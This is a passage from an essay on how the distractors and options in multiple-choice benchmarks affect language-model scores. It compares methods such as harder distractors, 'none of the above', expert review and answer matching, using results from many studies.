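Scores for 18 open models fell by 12.1 points on average, with falls ranging from about 7 to 19.7 points. The gaps between some models also changed. Qwen2.5 7B was 2.1 points behind Llama 3.1 70B on the original questions and 12.1 points behind on the new ones. Reasoning before answering reduced the average fall on MMLU and its variants only slightly, from 5.6 points to 5.2. Two small models trained to reason lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points when they reasoned first.

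Adding "none of the above" tests a different ability than improving a distractor does. When the correct answer is missing, the test-taker can't compare the distractors with it and needs a threshold for rejecting them all, as in a true/false test. Someone may know that iron is a better answer than magma and still choose magma when iron isn't listed.

The models' tendency to avoid "None of the above" could account for the whole drop in scores. The 18 models averaged 70.8% on the original questions. On four-option questions, a model with that score that never chose "None of the above" would get every question wrong when the correct answer was missing. Its score would fall by up to 18 points, even though its knowledge had not changed. Song and Park's models also tended to avoid "No Answer" when it replaced the correct answer.

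### Comparing the methods

| Method | What stays the same | Cost | Do people check that the options are wrong? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour selection, with captions | Caption and correct image | Low: one vector per caption | No | No comparison with other distractors |
| Adversarial filtering, in HellaSwag | Task format only | High: repeated training and paid workers | Yes | BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG and 47.3% on HellaSwag |
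| Model-written distractors, in D-GEN | Question and key | Moderate: train one model, then generate | Not in the MMLU test; raters judged 700 other items | 5 points lower on average, with nearly the same ranking |
| Ten options, in MMLU-Pro | Some of the questions | High: model calls and expert review | Yes | GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro |
| One hundred options | The 30 incorrect sentences | Moderate: no writing, but long prompts and many trials | No, three spell checkers do | 13 to 71 points lower than with four options from the full pool |
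| "None of the above" | Question and remaining options | Very low | Only in a sample used to test the classifier | 12.1 points lower on average |

HellaSwag and MMLU-Pro had the most thorough human checks, but they also changed the questions, so we can't tell from their lower scores how much harder the distractors became. D-GEN provides the cleanest comparison because it changed only the distractors. Its average fall in scores was the smallest in the table, perhaps because it was designed to imitate exam writers' distractors rather than to produce harder ones.

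## The case that a lower score is not a more valid one

Harder distractors lower scores, but so do faulty ones. A distractor may be a second correct answer, its wording may confuse a test-taker who knows the subject, or it may have been chosen because it fooled one particular model. In each case the score falls without the test measuring knowledge any better. People who raise this objection argue that a lower score alone doesn't show that new distractors are better.

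### What second correct answers cost

Suppose a share q of the items have a second correct answer, and a model knows everything the test covers. On those items it finds two right options, and the benchmark accepts only one. If the model picks each of them half the time, its expected score is

1 − q/2

If 20% of the items are faulty (q = 20%), with one extra correct answer each, a model that knows everything scores 90%. With m extra correct answers on each faulty item, its score is 1 − qm/(m + 1). If the same 20% of items have five extra correct answers each, its score falls to 83%.

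Less knowledgeable models lose less. Take a model that knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. A second correct answer doesn't affect its blind guesses, which still hit the key with probability 1/k, so its expected score is

p(1 − q/2) + (1 − p)/k

and the loss is pq/2. On four-option items with q at 20%, a model that knows 90% of the answers drops from 92.5% to 83.5%, and one that knows 50% drops from 62.5% to 57.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 26. Second correct answers therefore make a test look harder while making it worse at telling strong models from weak ones.

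The even split is an assumption. A model loses the full share q if it always picks the other correct answer, and nothing if it always picks the key. It can therefore score above 1 − q/2, for example if its training data included the benchmark and it learned which of two correct answers is the key.

### Borrowed options in a Turkish benchmark

*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) shows how much of a fall in scores can come from unchecked options. The benchmark has 12,000 Turkish questions in 58 subject sections. Each question has its five original options plus five copied word for word from other questions in the same section. For each question, a program collected up to 100 candidates, mostly from questions on the same topic or with similar wording. The language model Gemma 4 26B then picked five. It was instructed to avoid options that were also correct, but it had to pick five even when every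 candidate was poor.

An older benchmark, TR-MMLU, also contains 981 of the 12,000 questions, with only their original options. Bayram ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on both versions at a low reasoning setting. The table separates out the questions that a keyword search identified as having negated stems, such as "Which of these is not ...?"

| Stem | Questions | Five options | Ten options | Correct answers lost | Lost to borrowed options |
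|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 250 | 88.4% | 64.0% | 66 | 64 |
| Other | 731 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 49 | 38 |
| All | 981 | 93.7% | 83.1% | 115 | 102 |

Fewer lucky guesses explain very little of the 10.6-point fall. If the model knew a fixed share of the answers and guessed the rest, doubling the number of options would lower its score by only 0.8 points. The program also shuffled the options, but the new order probably played only a small part, since just 11 of the 115 lost answers went to original distractors (two more were invalid replies).

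The fall was 24.4 points on negated stems and 5.9 on the others. Negated stems caused trouble because almost any option from outside the category is correct, as in Song and Park's city-name test. On the full TR-MMLU, with its original five options, GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.2 points lower on negated stems than on the rest. On the full ten-option benchmark, the gap was 21 to 32 points for each of the five models Bayram tested.

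Suppose extra correct answers caused the entire fall in score on negated stems, and the model split evenly between the correct options. If each faulty item had one extra correct answer, about 55% of the negated items would have to be faulty. If all five borrowed options were correct in each faulty item, about a third would be enough.

A model may also choose a borrowed option because it is a good distractor, so its choices alone can't show whether that option is also correct. Bayram had two people review 200 of the 12,000 questions, about half of them negated. The first reviewer recorded more than one correct answer on 47 questions, and on 43 of these both the key and a borrowed option were defensible. The second recorded more than one correct answer on 31 questions, including 15 where both the key and a borrowed option were defensible, and left another 25 unresolved.

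After weighting to represent the whole benchmark, 15.6% of questions in the first set of records and 6.3% in the second have both a correct key and a correct borrowed option. If GPT-6 Astra chose equally often between the two, these questions would account for about 7 or 3 points, respectively, of its 10.6-point fall. Questions with several correct borrowed options would add to that.

Bayram documents serious weaknesses in the audit. The reviewers were native Turkish speakers with degrees, but not experts in the 58 subjects, and nobody recorded whether they used AI tools. A script filled in the second reviewer's ratings of individual borrowed options, marking all 1,000 as valid distractors, and Bayram discounts those ratings. Corrections to the second reviewer's answers also drew on the first reviewer's, so the two sets of records aren't independent. The audit shows that second correct answers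 are a real problem in this benchmark, but not how common they are. Bayram advises against using the ten-option scores to rank models.

### Faults in twelve established benchmarks

Turkish MMLU Pro is an extreme case because a model chose the options and no person screened them. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, looked for faults in benchmarks that researchers already use. Their tool has language models judge each item for three kinds of flaw:

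- **Contamination.** The item appears on the web in the same or nearly the same words, so a model may have memorised it. The tool runs a web search and a model compares the results with the item.
- **Shortcuts.** Three strong models try to answer from the options alone and then guess what the question was. The tool flags the item if they find the key by majority vote but can't reconstruct the question. Working out the question from the options takes relevant knowledge, so the tool doesn't count that as a shortcut.
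- **Writing errors.** The item breaks one or more of 19 rules from a checklist for nursing exams. Among other things, the rules require plausible distractors, exactly one best answer, clear language, and options that fit the stem grammatically.

Balepur and colleagues tested how well 23 models can judge these things by comparing them with 8,042 human labels. About half of the labels came from an existing study of student exams. A researcher assigned each of the others, and a second researcher relabeled a sample and agreed more than 80% of the time. The best model judges matched the human labels on 82% of cases for shortcuts, 82% for writing errors in benchmark items and 71% for contamination. Declaring every item free of writing errors would have matched 74% of the labels, so the 82% for writing errors is weaker than it looks. The tool's percentages are therefore estimates, more useful for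 comparing benchmarks than for counting faults exactly.

Balepur and colleagues then ran the tool on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. It found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online and flagged shortcuts in 23% of the items in SocialIQA, a test of social common sense. In seven of the benchmarks, at least 90% of the items broke two or more writing rules, which exam specialists consider unacceptable. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two, and the average was about eight. Some violations come from the task itself. HellaSwag asks for the continuation of a scene, so its stems can hardly meet the rule that a stem must state the whole problem.

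The tool flagged flaws at much lower rates in the four benchmarks taken from student exams than in the eight written by crowdworkers, researchers or models. It flagged implausible distractors in 11% of the exam items and 56% of the others, and more than one correct answer in 8% of the exam items and 30% of the others. If those last two figures were exact, and a model that knew everything picked the answer marked correct half the time on items with more than one correct answer, it would score 96% on the exam items and 85% on the others.

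Ten models averaged 75% on items in which the tool found two or more writing errors and 84% on the rest, averaged over the benchmarks. The two groups contain different questions, so the errors may not have caused the whole difference. Balepur and colleagues also estimated each item's *discrimination*, a measure of how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It averaged 1.27 for items with two or more errors and 1.33 for the others. (These figures come from the paper's table, but its text states the reverse.) The difference is small, but the items with lower scores were no better at separating models, and may have been slightly worse.

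Writing errors also affected the ranking. Removing the contaminated items, or those with shortcuts, left all ten models in the same order. Removing the items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random only made these two models swap places. The writing errors therefore had an effect beyond that of having fewer items, though only among models whose scores were already close.

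### How fixing one fault can add another

MMLU-Pro is the most important test of the objection because its builders wanted harder distractors and paid for expert review. The ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. But the tool flagged implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro items, compared with 7% of MMLU items, and more than one correct answer in 22%, compared with 10%.

One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but one of the model-written distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing. A model that works out the physics correctly still has to choose between them. Balepur and colleagues point out that such an option lowers accuracy only because models are split over which wording to pick.

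Implausible distractors raise scores by making an item easier than one with ten plausible options, while second correct answers lower scores for reasons unrelated to knowledge. By the formula above, raising q from 10% to 22% would lower an average model's score by 4 or 5 points, so second correct answers could account for roughly a quarter of the 16-point fall. The rest could come from better distractors, a lower chance rate and the harder questions the builders added.

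The same arithmetic may help explain why the leading models have such similar scores on MMLU-Pro. With q at 22%, a model that knew everything and split evenly would score 89%. The top three scores that Artificial Analysis lists are all within a point of that. The match could be a coincidence, since the tool's estimate of q is rough and the models may not split evenly. But if it isn't, the best models' remaining errors are largely disagreements about wording, and small differences between their scores are weak evidence of what they know.

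GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, cut the share of items with more than one correct answer from 18% to 4%, by the tool's estimate. The formula predicts that this would raise the ten models' average score by about 5 points, and it rose by 6, from 78% to 84%. The filtering removed other faults too, so the close match doesn't prove that removing second correct answers caused the rise. The filtering also increased the share of items whose options didn't fit the stem grammatically, or didn't match one another, from 68% to 79%.

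### Clues left by small edits to the key

A builder may make a distractor hard by changing one detail of the correct answer. Several distractors made this way can give the answer away, as in the Declaration of the Rights of Man item, because the correct answer is the option most like all the others.

Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024) found a model using this clue in *TemporalBench*. People wrote detailed captions for about 2,000 short videos, and language models changed details in those captions to make the wrong ones. Given a correct caption and three edited versions, but no video, GPT-4o picked the correct one 83.3% of the time.

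They then kept the correct caption and one wrong caption, and edited the wrong one to make the other two distractors, so that it was now the caption most like the others. GPT-4o chose that caption 66.4% of the time and the correct one only 17.7%, below the chance rate of 25%. The model was following the pattern of edits, so the same wrong captions could produce a very high score or a very low one, and neither would reflect any understanding of the video.

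Cai and colleagues solved this by showing the correct caption beside one distractor at a time and giving credit only if the model got every pair right. With two options, neither can be the central one. GPT-4o scored 38.5% this way when it saw the video, against 67.9% for people. But splitting the items didn't remove every clue. Without the video, GPT-4o still chose correctly in 67.7% of the individual pairs, compared with 75.7% with it, so most of its advantage over the 50% expected from random guessing came from the text.

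A clumsy edit can also leave a distractor that makes no sense. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined tests in which a model has to match a picture with its caption, which were meant to show whether models can distinguish who is doing what to whom. Programs had made the wrong captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, which produced sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse." The paper tested two models without the pictures, one that rated how plausible a sentence was and one that rated its grammar. On nine of ten tasks, at least one of them beat the best of 17 image-and-text matching models.

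For their own test, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions, then checked them by hand against the pictures, because a sensible edit can also be true. If "child" is changed to "girl", for example, the caption may still describe the picture. They then dropped items until the plausibility and grammar ratings favoured the wrong caption as often as the right one. On the new test, training methods that had seemed to teach models to read pictures more carefully brought only limited gains.

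These experiments used models that are now old, but the clues are in the options and don't depend on a particular model. The experiments also complicate the case for harder distractors. An embedding model may classify a distractor made by editing the correct answer as hard, but that distractor can raise scores if the edits follow a pattern, or lower them if the edited answer is also true.

### Distractors that fool one model

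Adversarial filtering, which keeps the distractors that mislead a chosen model, can unfairly penalize that model and others that make similar mistakes. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each would fall for 20% of the candidate distractors in a two-option test. If the test's builder keeps only the distractors that fool A, A scores zero. B scores 80% if its mistakes are independent of A's, but only 50% if it shares half of A's mistakes because both were developed from the same pretrained model.

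*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined this problem with AFLite, a related method that removes whole items a model finds easy instead of replacing their distractors. Filtering with stronger models lowered every model's score. But the models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and the test could be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

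Filtering also narrowed the spread of scores. On two datasets that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the strongest filters left all the models between about 35% and 45%. In a range that narrow, a few more correct answers can change a model's rank. A benchmark builder who looked only at the falling scores would have concluded that the test had improved.

The bias is hard to detect when a single model selects the distractors. Gemma 4 26B chose the options for Turkish MMLU Pro and was also one of the five models tested on it. It scored 57.5%, but Bayram had no version with another model's choices for comparison, so it is unknown whether choosing the options raised or lowered its score. Filtering with several unrelated models would reduce the problem, since no single model's weaknesses would determine which distractors stay.

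### How many options human exams need

Researchers who study exams have long doubted that more options make a better test. Rodriguez (2005), in *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items*, combined the results of 80 years of research and recommended three options, one correct and two plausible. According to a passage reprinted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018), the usual advice to write as many plausible distractors as feasible is sound, but "in most cases, only three are feasible", including the correct answer. Examinees also answer three-option items faster, so an exam can cover more of the subject in the same time.

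Data on individual distractors support this. *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam* explains that exam researchers call a distractor functional if at least 5% of examinees choose it and those who do tend to have lower scores overall. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* found that, of 1,920 distractors in five-option items, 55.3% were each chosen by fewer than 5% of examinees and 17.8% were chosen by nobody. Its simulation predicted that cutting every item to three options would raise the average mark by only 3%.

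*A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items* also found, using real exams taken by medical trainees, that three-option items were 2 points easier on one exam and no easier on another, and that they separated strong trainees from weak ones about as well as four-option items did.

The finding applies only partly to language models. Reading time constrains a model less, so shorter items bring less benefit, and using three options raises the chance rate to 33%. A model may also choose a wrong option that no student would. And some tasks provide plenty of good distractors. Lee and Son could offer 99 because any correctly spelled sentence was a valid wrong answer to their question. Most factual questions have far fewer good distractors, so a builder who insists on nine will run out and start adding options that are absurd or correct, the two faults that became more common in MMLU-Pro.

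### Keeping hard distractors and removing the faults

Supporters of harder distractors can accept nearly all of this evidence and still disagree with the conclusion. Second correct answers, leftover clues and dependence on one model are faults that come from how builders make and check distractors. Easy distractors have faults too, and keeping them doesn't make a score valid.

The simplest remedy is to let the number of options vary. Bayram recommends that builders add fewer options, or reject the item, when they can't find five that are definitely wrong. On a negated stem, they should check that each new option belongs to the category in question. MMLU-Pro already lets the number of options vary to some extent.

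Expert review, the other main remedy, has a mixed record. Experts removed many second correct answers from MMLU-Pro, but they never saw the ones the screening model had missed. Balepur and colleagues offer their tool for tracking progress over repeated rounds of correction, but warn against relying on it without human review.

Exam statistics could help experts find the items that need review. A good distractor attracts weak test-takers more than strong ones, and *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* counts a distractor as non-functioning if it does the opposite. In a benchmark, an option that strong models choose more often than weak ones may be a second correct answer, or the key may be wrong. Checking for this requires only the models' existing answers. The check would miss an option that fools weak and strong models equally. It also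 can't distinguish a second correct answer from a mistake that only well-informed models make, so a person still has to decide whether a flagged option is correct.

Builders can also report a separate score for items that experts have confirmed to have one correct answer. If a model's score falls by 10 points on the full benchmark but only 3 on those items, most of the fall came from the other items. In Turkish MMLU Pro, the 5.9-point fall on stems without negation is the most likely to reflect genuine difficulty, but Bayram cautions that the borrowed options on those items may also be faulty.

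To separate the possible causes, Bayram proposes giving models the same questions in four forms:

1. the five original options in their original order
2. the original options in the same order, followed by the five borrowed ones
3. the borrowed options mixed in among the originals, which keep their relative order
4. all ten options shuffled

Comparing the first and second forms would show the effect of adding the options, and the later forms would show how much position and order matter. Bayram has not yet run this experiment, and independent experts would still need to establish which of the added options are wrong.

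## The case for removing the options

People usually ask a language model a question without giving it a list of answers to choose from. In their 2025 critique of multiple choice, Balepur and colleagues estimate that 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to judge or compare answers, but 32% of the tasks in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, are multiple choice.

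Some researchers conclude that the problem is the list of options. Given any list, a model can choose an answer instead of producing one, so on this view no choice of distractors can fully repair the format. Chandak, Goel and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They want researchers to stop making multiple-choice tests harder and instead grade answers that models write without seeing any options.

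### Choosing, checking and producing

Suppose a test asks which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8,051, and offers "83 × 97", "83 × 93", "87 × 97" and "89 × 93". Only the first product ends in 1, so a test-taker can choose correctly by looking at the last digits. Checking "83 × 97" without the other options would take a full multiplication, and finding it without any options would take a search for factors. A test builder could add distractors whose products also end in 1, such as "73 × 107", to push the test-taker to multiply. But no distractor can make the test-taker search for the factors, because the correct pair is always among the options.

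Anyone who can check whether an answer is correct can also answer a multiple-choice question, by checking each option in turn. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone choosing between options relies on knowing that one of them is right. If a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. Chandak and colleagues point out that when a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking one. For example, most people can write a true sentence about Portugal, but checking an arbitrary one may take an expert.

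They measured the difference on MMLU-Pro and on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had nearly solved both, judging by their multiple-choice scores. When the models had to answer without options, even those with 32 billion parameters were right only about 60% of the time.

### Guessing from the options alone

*Choices-only accuracy* is a model's score when it sees the options but not the question. The hidden-question tests described earlier measured it with ordinary models, whereas Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on the benchmark's own training set if it had one, and otherwise on half of the test set, then measured its accuracy on items it hadn't seen.

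The last column of the table is corrected for guessing. SuperGPQA is a graduate-level test that experts wrote with help from models. MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, which the classifier wasn't given either.

| Benchmark | Chance | Classifier's accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
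| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

Some of the clues are easy to see. In an MMLU-Pro item about cells, the correct answer lists six components and is much longer than any wrong one. In another, about the entropy of a gas, the correct answer is "0" and the other nine options all end in "J/K". Options written by models may contain more such clues. The classifier scored 39% on MMLU and 61% on an imitation of it in which a model had written both the questions and the options.

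GoldenSwag was an attempt to repair HellaSwag, and ordinary models score lower on it than on the original when they aren't shown the question. But the trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag. This may be because its filtering removed many items with more than one correct answer, which would have been hard to classify.

Chandak and colleagues also suggest that cutting TruthfulQA to two options made guessing easier, but the evidence for that is weaker. Turner's rules would score 79.6% on the old version, slightly below the classifier's 83% on the new one. After correction for random guessing, though, the old version appears easier to guess, at 74% against 66%. The two methods are also very different, so the comparison shows only that the revision didn't solve the problem.

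As with Turner's rules, the existence of this shortcut doesn't prove that models use it in a normal test, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro's options alone with special training, but only 23% without it. Suppose a model knew 60% of the answers on MMLU-Pro and, on the rest, used the clues as effectively as the trained classifier. It would score 76%, compared with 64% if it guessed blindly. Under the same assumptions, it would score 97% instead of 70% on GoldenSwag. The higher scores are close to a worst case, because the classifier was trained to read clues and other models may lack that training.

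### How answer matching works

Answer matching removes the options and uses a second model to grade what the first one writes:

1. The evaluator selects questions that make sense without the options and have only one correct answer, apart from differences in wording.
2. The tested model sees the question alone and writes an answer.
3. A second model, the matcher, sees the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer. It decides whether the two answers match in the context of the question.
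4. The score is the share of answers that match.

The reference answer is usually the one in the original multiple-choice answer key. Chandak and colleagues prompt the matcher to compare the two answers without working out whether either is correct. An answer matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference, so "Labrador" matches "dog". The wording can differ, but numbers must agree to within 1%.

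Matching an answer to a reference often only requires a model to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit, whereas the more common practice of asking a model to judge an answer without a reference requires knowledge of the subject.

To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, which measures how far two graders agree beyond chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two graders mark shares p and q of the answers correct, and m is the average of p and q, then Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)². When the graders agree on every answer, π is 1. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right and a useless grader marks everything correct. The grader agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but π is about −0.18.

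They began with MATH because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is equivalent to the reference. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program on which problems Qwen2.5-7B could solve.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference answer | 0.72 |
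| Multiple choice, with the model judging each option on its own | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Separate scoring of each option by its probability | 0.07 |

When ordinary multiple choice disagreed with the program, 85% of the time multiple choice had given credit for a problem the model couldn't solve without the options. Judging each option on its own produced an average score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the low agreement means it often gave credit for the wrong problems. So a test can have a realistic average and still be a poor guide to which questions a model can answer.

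For questions with answers in words, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The responses came from four models. The graders kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that they both considered specific enough and that had one answer. On these, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges that didn't see a reference answer did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers.

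Switching to answer matching also changed the ranking of 17 models, and some of the changes were statistically significant. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while WizardLM 2 and a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 fell. With only 126 questions on GPQA-Diamond, a score near 60% has a standard error of more than 4 points, so small changes in rank there mean little. The choice of matcher did not significantly change the order.

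Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Most of the cost of an evaluation comes from the tested model's output, and every model wrote more when it was given options. Typically, a model first solved the problem without using the options, and if its answer wasn't listed, it tried again or went through the options one by one.

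### How much the options add

Chandak and colleagues started with existing multiple-choice questions, while Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, added options to three sets of factual questions written for free answers. GPT-4o mini wrote three plausible wrong answers for each question, of the same type as the correct one. Nine models then answered the questions with and without the options. The last column of the table shows what GPT-4o would have scored with options if it had guessed blindly on the questions it couldn't answer without them.

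| Questions | GPT-4o, free answer | GPT-4o, four options | Expected from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 35% | 73% | 51% |
| FaVIQ | 56% | 81% | 67% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 96% | 92% |

On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, the options added 38 points, and guessing explains only 16 of them. The other 22 could come from partial knowledge. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and a model that can't recall Michio Sugeno's name may still recognise it as the best fit in a list. Weak distractors could also explain part of the gain, since GPT-4o mini wrote them and Chhikara didn't test whether models could pick the correct answer without seeing the question.

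The options also hid overconfidence. A leading model answered the award question with "Geoffrey Hinton" and gave its confidence as 93%. Across SimpleQA, the average gap between GPT-4o's stated confidence and its accuracy was 45 points without options and 4 points with them.

Newer models also lose points when they have to answer freely. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA-Diamond and had a panel of models grade the answers. For the 11 models tested both ways, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%. Correcting the multiple-choice scores for guessing lowers them to 55% and 88%, so luck could account for most of the average drop but only a small part of the best model's. Removing the options may also have made some questions unanswerable. Chandak and colleagues' graders had rejected 72 of the 198 questions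 as too vague without options or as having several correct answers.

Options don't always help. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) compares five commercial models' answers to questions about long recordings, with and without options, and reports that 19% of answers were right only with options and 6% were right only without them. The comparison leaves out the answers that earned partial credit without options, which were about 39%. In one item, all five models picked the right time from four timestamps, but none could give the time without them. In another, all five summarised a recording correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when the same summary was one of the options.

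In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test built from difficult medical cases, seven systems handled six cases both with and without answer options. Sixteen of the 42 verdicts changed when the options were removed, ten from fail to pass and six from pass to fail. But six of those ten changes to a pass came from a single case about the cervical spine, so the result is weak evidence about which format is generally harder.

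### How reasoning models use the options

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives them more opportunity to use the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 25 models on 15 benchmarks and varied when the models saw the options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when the options were visible from the start than when they answered freely. The gap was largest for reasoning models. Small models often did worse with options, apparently because the distractors misled them.

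Lucky guesses don't explain the whole gap. When Raman and colleagues added the expected benefit of blind guessing to the free-response scores, reasoning models still tended to do better with options.

One explanation is that a model calculates a wrong value and picks the option closest to it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found many such responses, including some in which the model wrote that its result wasn't on the list before choosing the nearest option. But of the questions that reasoning models got right only with options, Raman and colleagues could attribute only about 23% to this. A model can also work backwards by trying each option in the question, as a test-taker could by multiplying out each pair in the 8,051 item, and better distractors can't prevent that.

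A more direct test separated reasoning from choosing. The model first reasoned and answered without the options, then saw them and had to pick a letter immediately. Raman and colleagues counted the model as correct if either its first answer or its letter was right. Even with this generous scoring, the three largest non-reasoning models did better when they could see the options while reasoning, and the Qwen3 models did better by a wider margin. The test didn't cover the other reasoning models because the researchers couldn't stop them from reasoning again after seeing the options.

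Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is still a good stand-in for free answers if the model has to finish reasoning before it sees the options. Withholding the options until then could be a compromise for benchmarks that need automatic grading, although it is hard to enforce on models that always reason before they reply.

### What choices-only accuracy shows

Chandak and colleagues see high choices-only accuracy as a sign that a benchmark overstates what models can do. Balepur and co-authors dispute this in papers from 2024 and 2025. They argue that a model may work out the missing question from the options, which requires some of the knowledge the item tests.

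*BenchMarker*, by Balepur and colleagues, uses an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other things are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for the right reason.

If models rely on shortcuts, even a classifier with very little knowledge should do well, and models should often pick the correct answer with no idea what the question is. If models instead infer the question from the options, they should guess it correctly mainly when they also pick the correct answer.

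Each prediction has some support. Chandak and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeBERTa, an older model with about 500 million parameters. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on HellaSwag, MMLU and the two-option TruthfulQA, probably without reconstructing the questions, but it learned nothing useful on the ten-option benchmarks.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) provided the first evidence of inference. The researchers gave four models only the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer letter, by up to 33 points. To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers showed them the question with four blank or identical options, so that only a memorised letter could help, and accuracy stayed near the baseline. On ARC and MMLU, the models were also less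 accurate when they judged each option alone than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing them.

The models then wrote a question to fit the options and answered it. Their accuracy was similar to their ordinary choices-only accuracy, and usually higher than when they were given a random question. The researchers examined a sample of the questions Llama 2 70B wrote for ARC. Among 43 cases in which it wrote an answerable question and picked the key, its question matched the original 42% of the time. When it picked a distractor, its question never matched. The researchers conclude that models do sometimes infer the original question from the options, but that this can't explain all of their choices-only accuracy.

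Stronger models seem to infer the missing question more often. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. The best, GPT-5, reached 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions. Reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 of 36 comparisons when the models could see the question, but in only 15 when they couldn't. The researchers then read 180 of the models' reasoning traces. On ARC, when a trace included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original 83% of the time if the model's answer was right, but only 9% of the time if it was wrong.

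That contrast probably overstates how much inference contributes. A model that picks the key through a shortcut may then make up a question to fit it, and that question will resemble the original more than one made up to fit a distractor. A model that had memorised an item could also reconstruct its question, and nearly half of TruthfulQA is online. *BenchMarker*'s estimate of guessable items on that benchmark falls from 83% to 6% once it excludes items whose question the models could infer, but some of that fall may reflect memorisation.

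The traces also contain clear shortcuts. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat, with the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model chose the glass bottle.

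None of this shows what models do when they can see the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that share two options but have different answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain", and one question asks what some aerosols block while the other asks what increases moisture. A model that ignores the questions and always picks the same option will get exactly one of each pair right. Balepur and Rudinger used a program to find 820 such questions in six existing benchmarks, by searching for pairs in which the correct answer to each question was a wrong option for the other.

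Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on these questions as on the full benchmarks, with Kendall correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 under two prompts. If some models had owed their high ranks to shortcuts, they would have ranked lower on these questions. But like Hangya and colleagues' correlations, a stable ranking doesn't rule out inflated scores. The models are also several generations old.

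Whether inferring the question from the options counts as inflation depends on what the score is for. If a benchmark is meant to show that a model knows about recycling, a model that infers the question has shown some of that knowledge. But the score is still inflated if it is meant to predict how often the model will answer users correctly, because users wouldn't supply the options. Chandak and colleagues want this second kind of score, so their case doesn't depend on models using shallow clues.

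### Limits of answer matching

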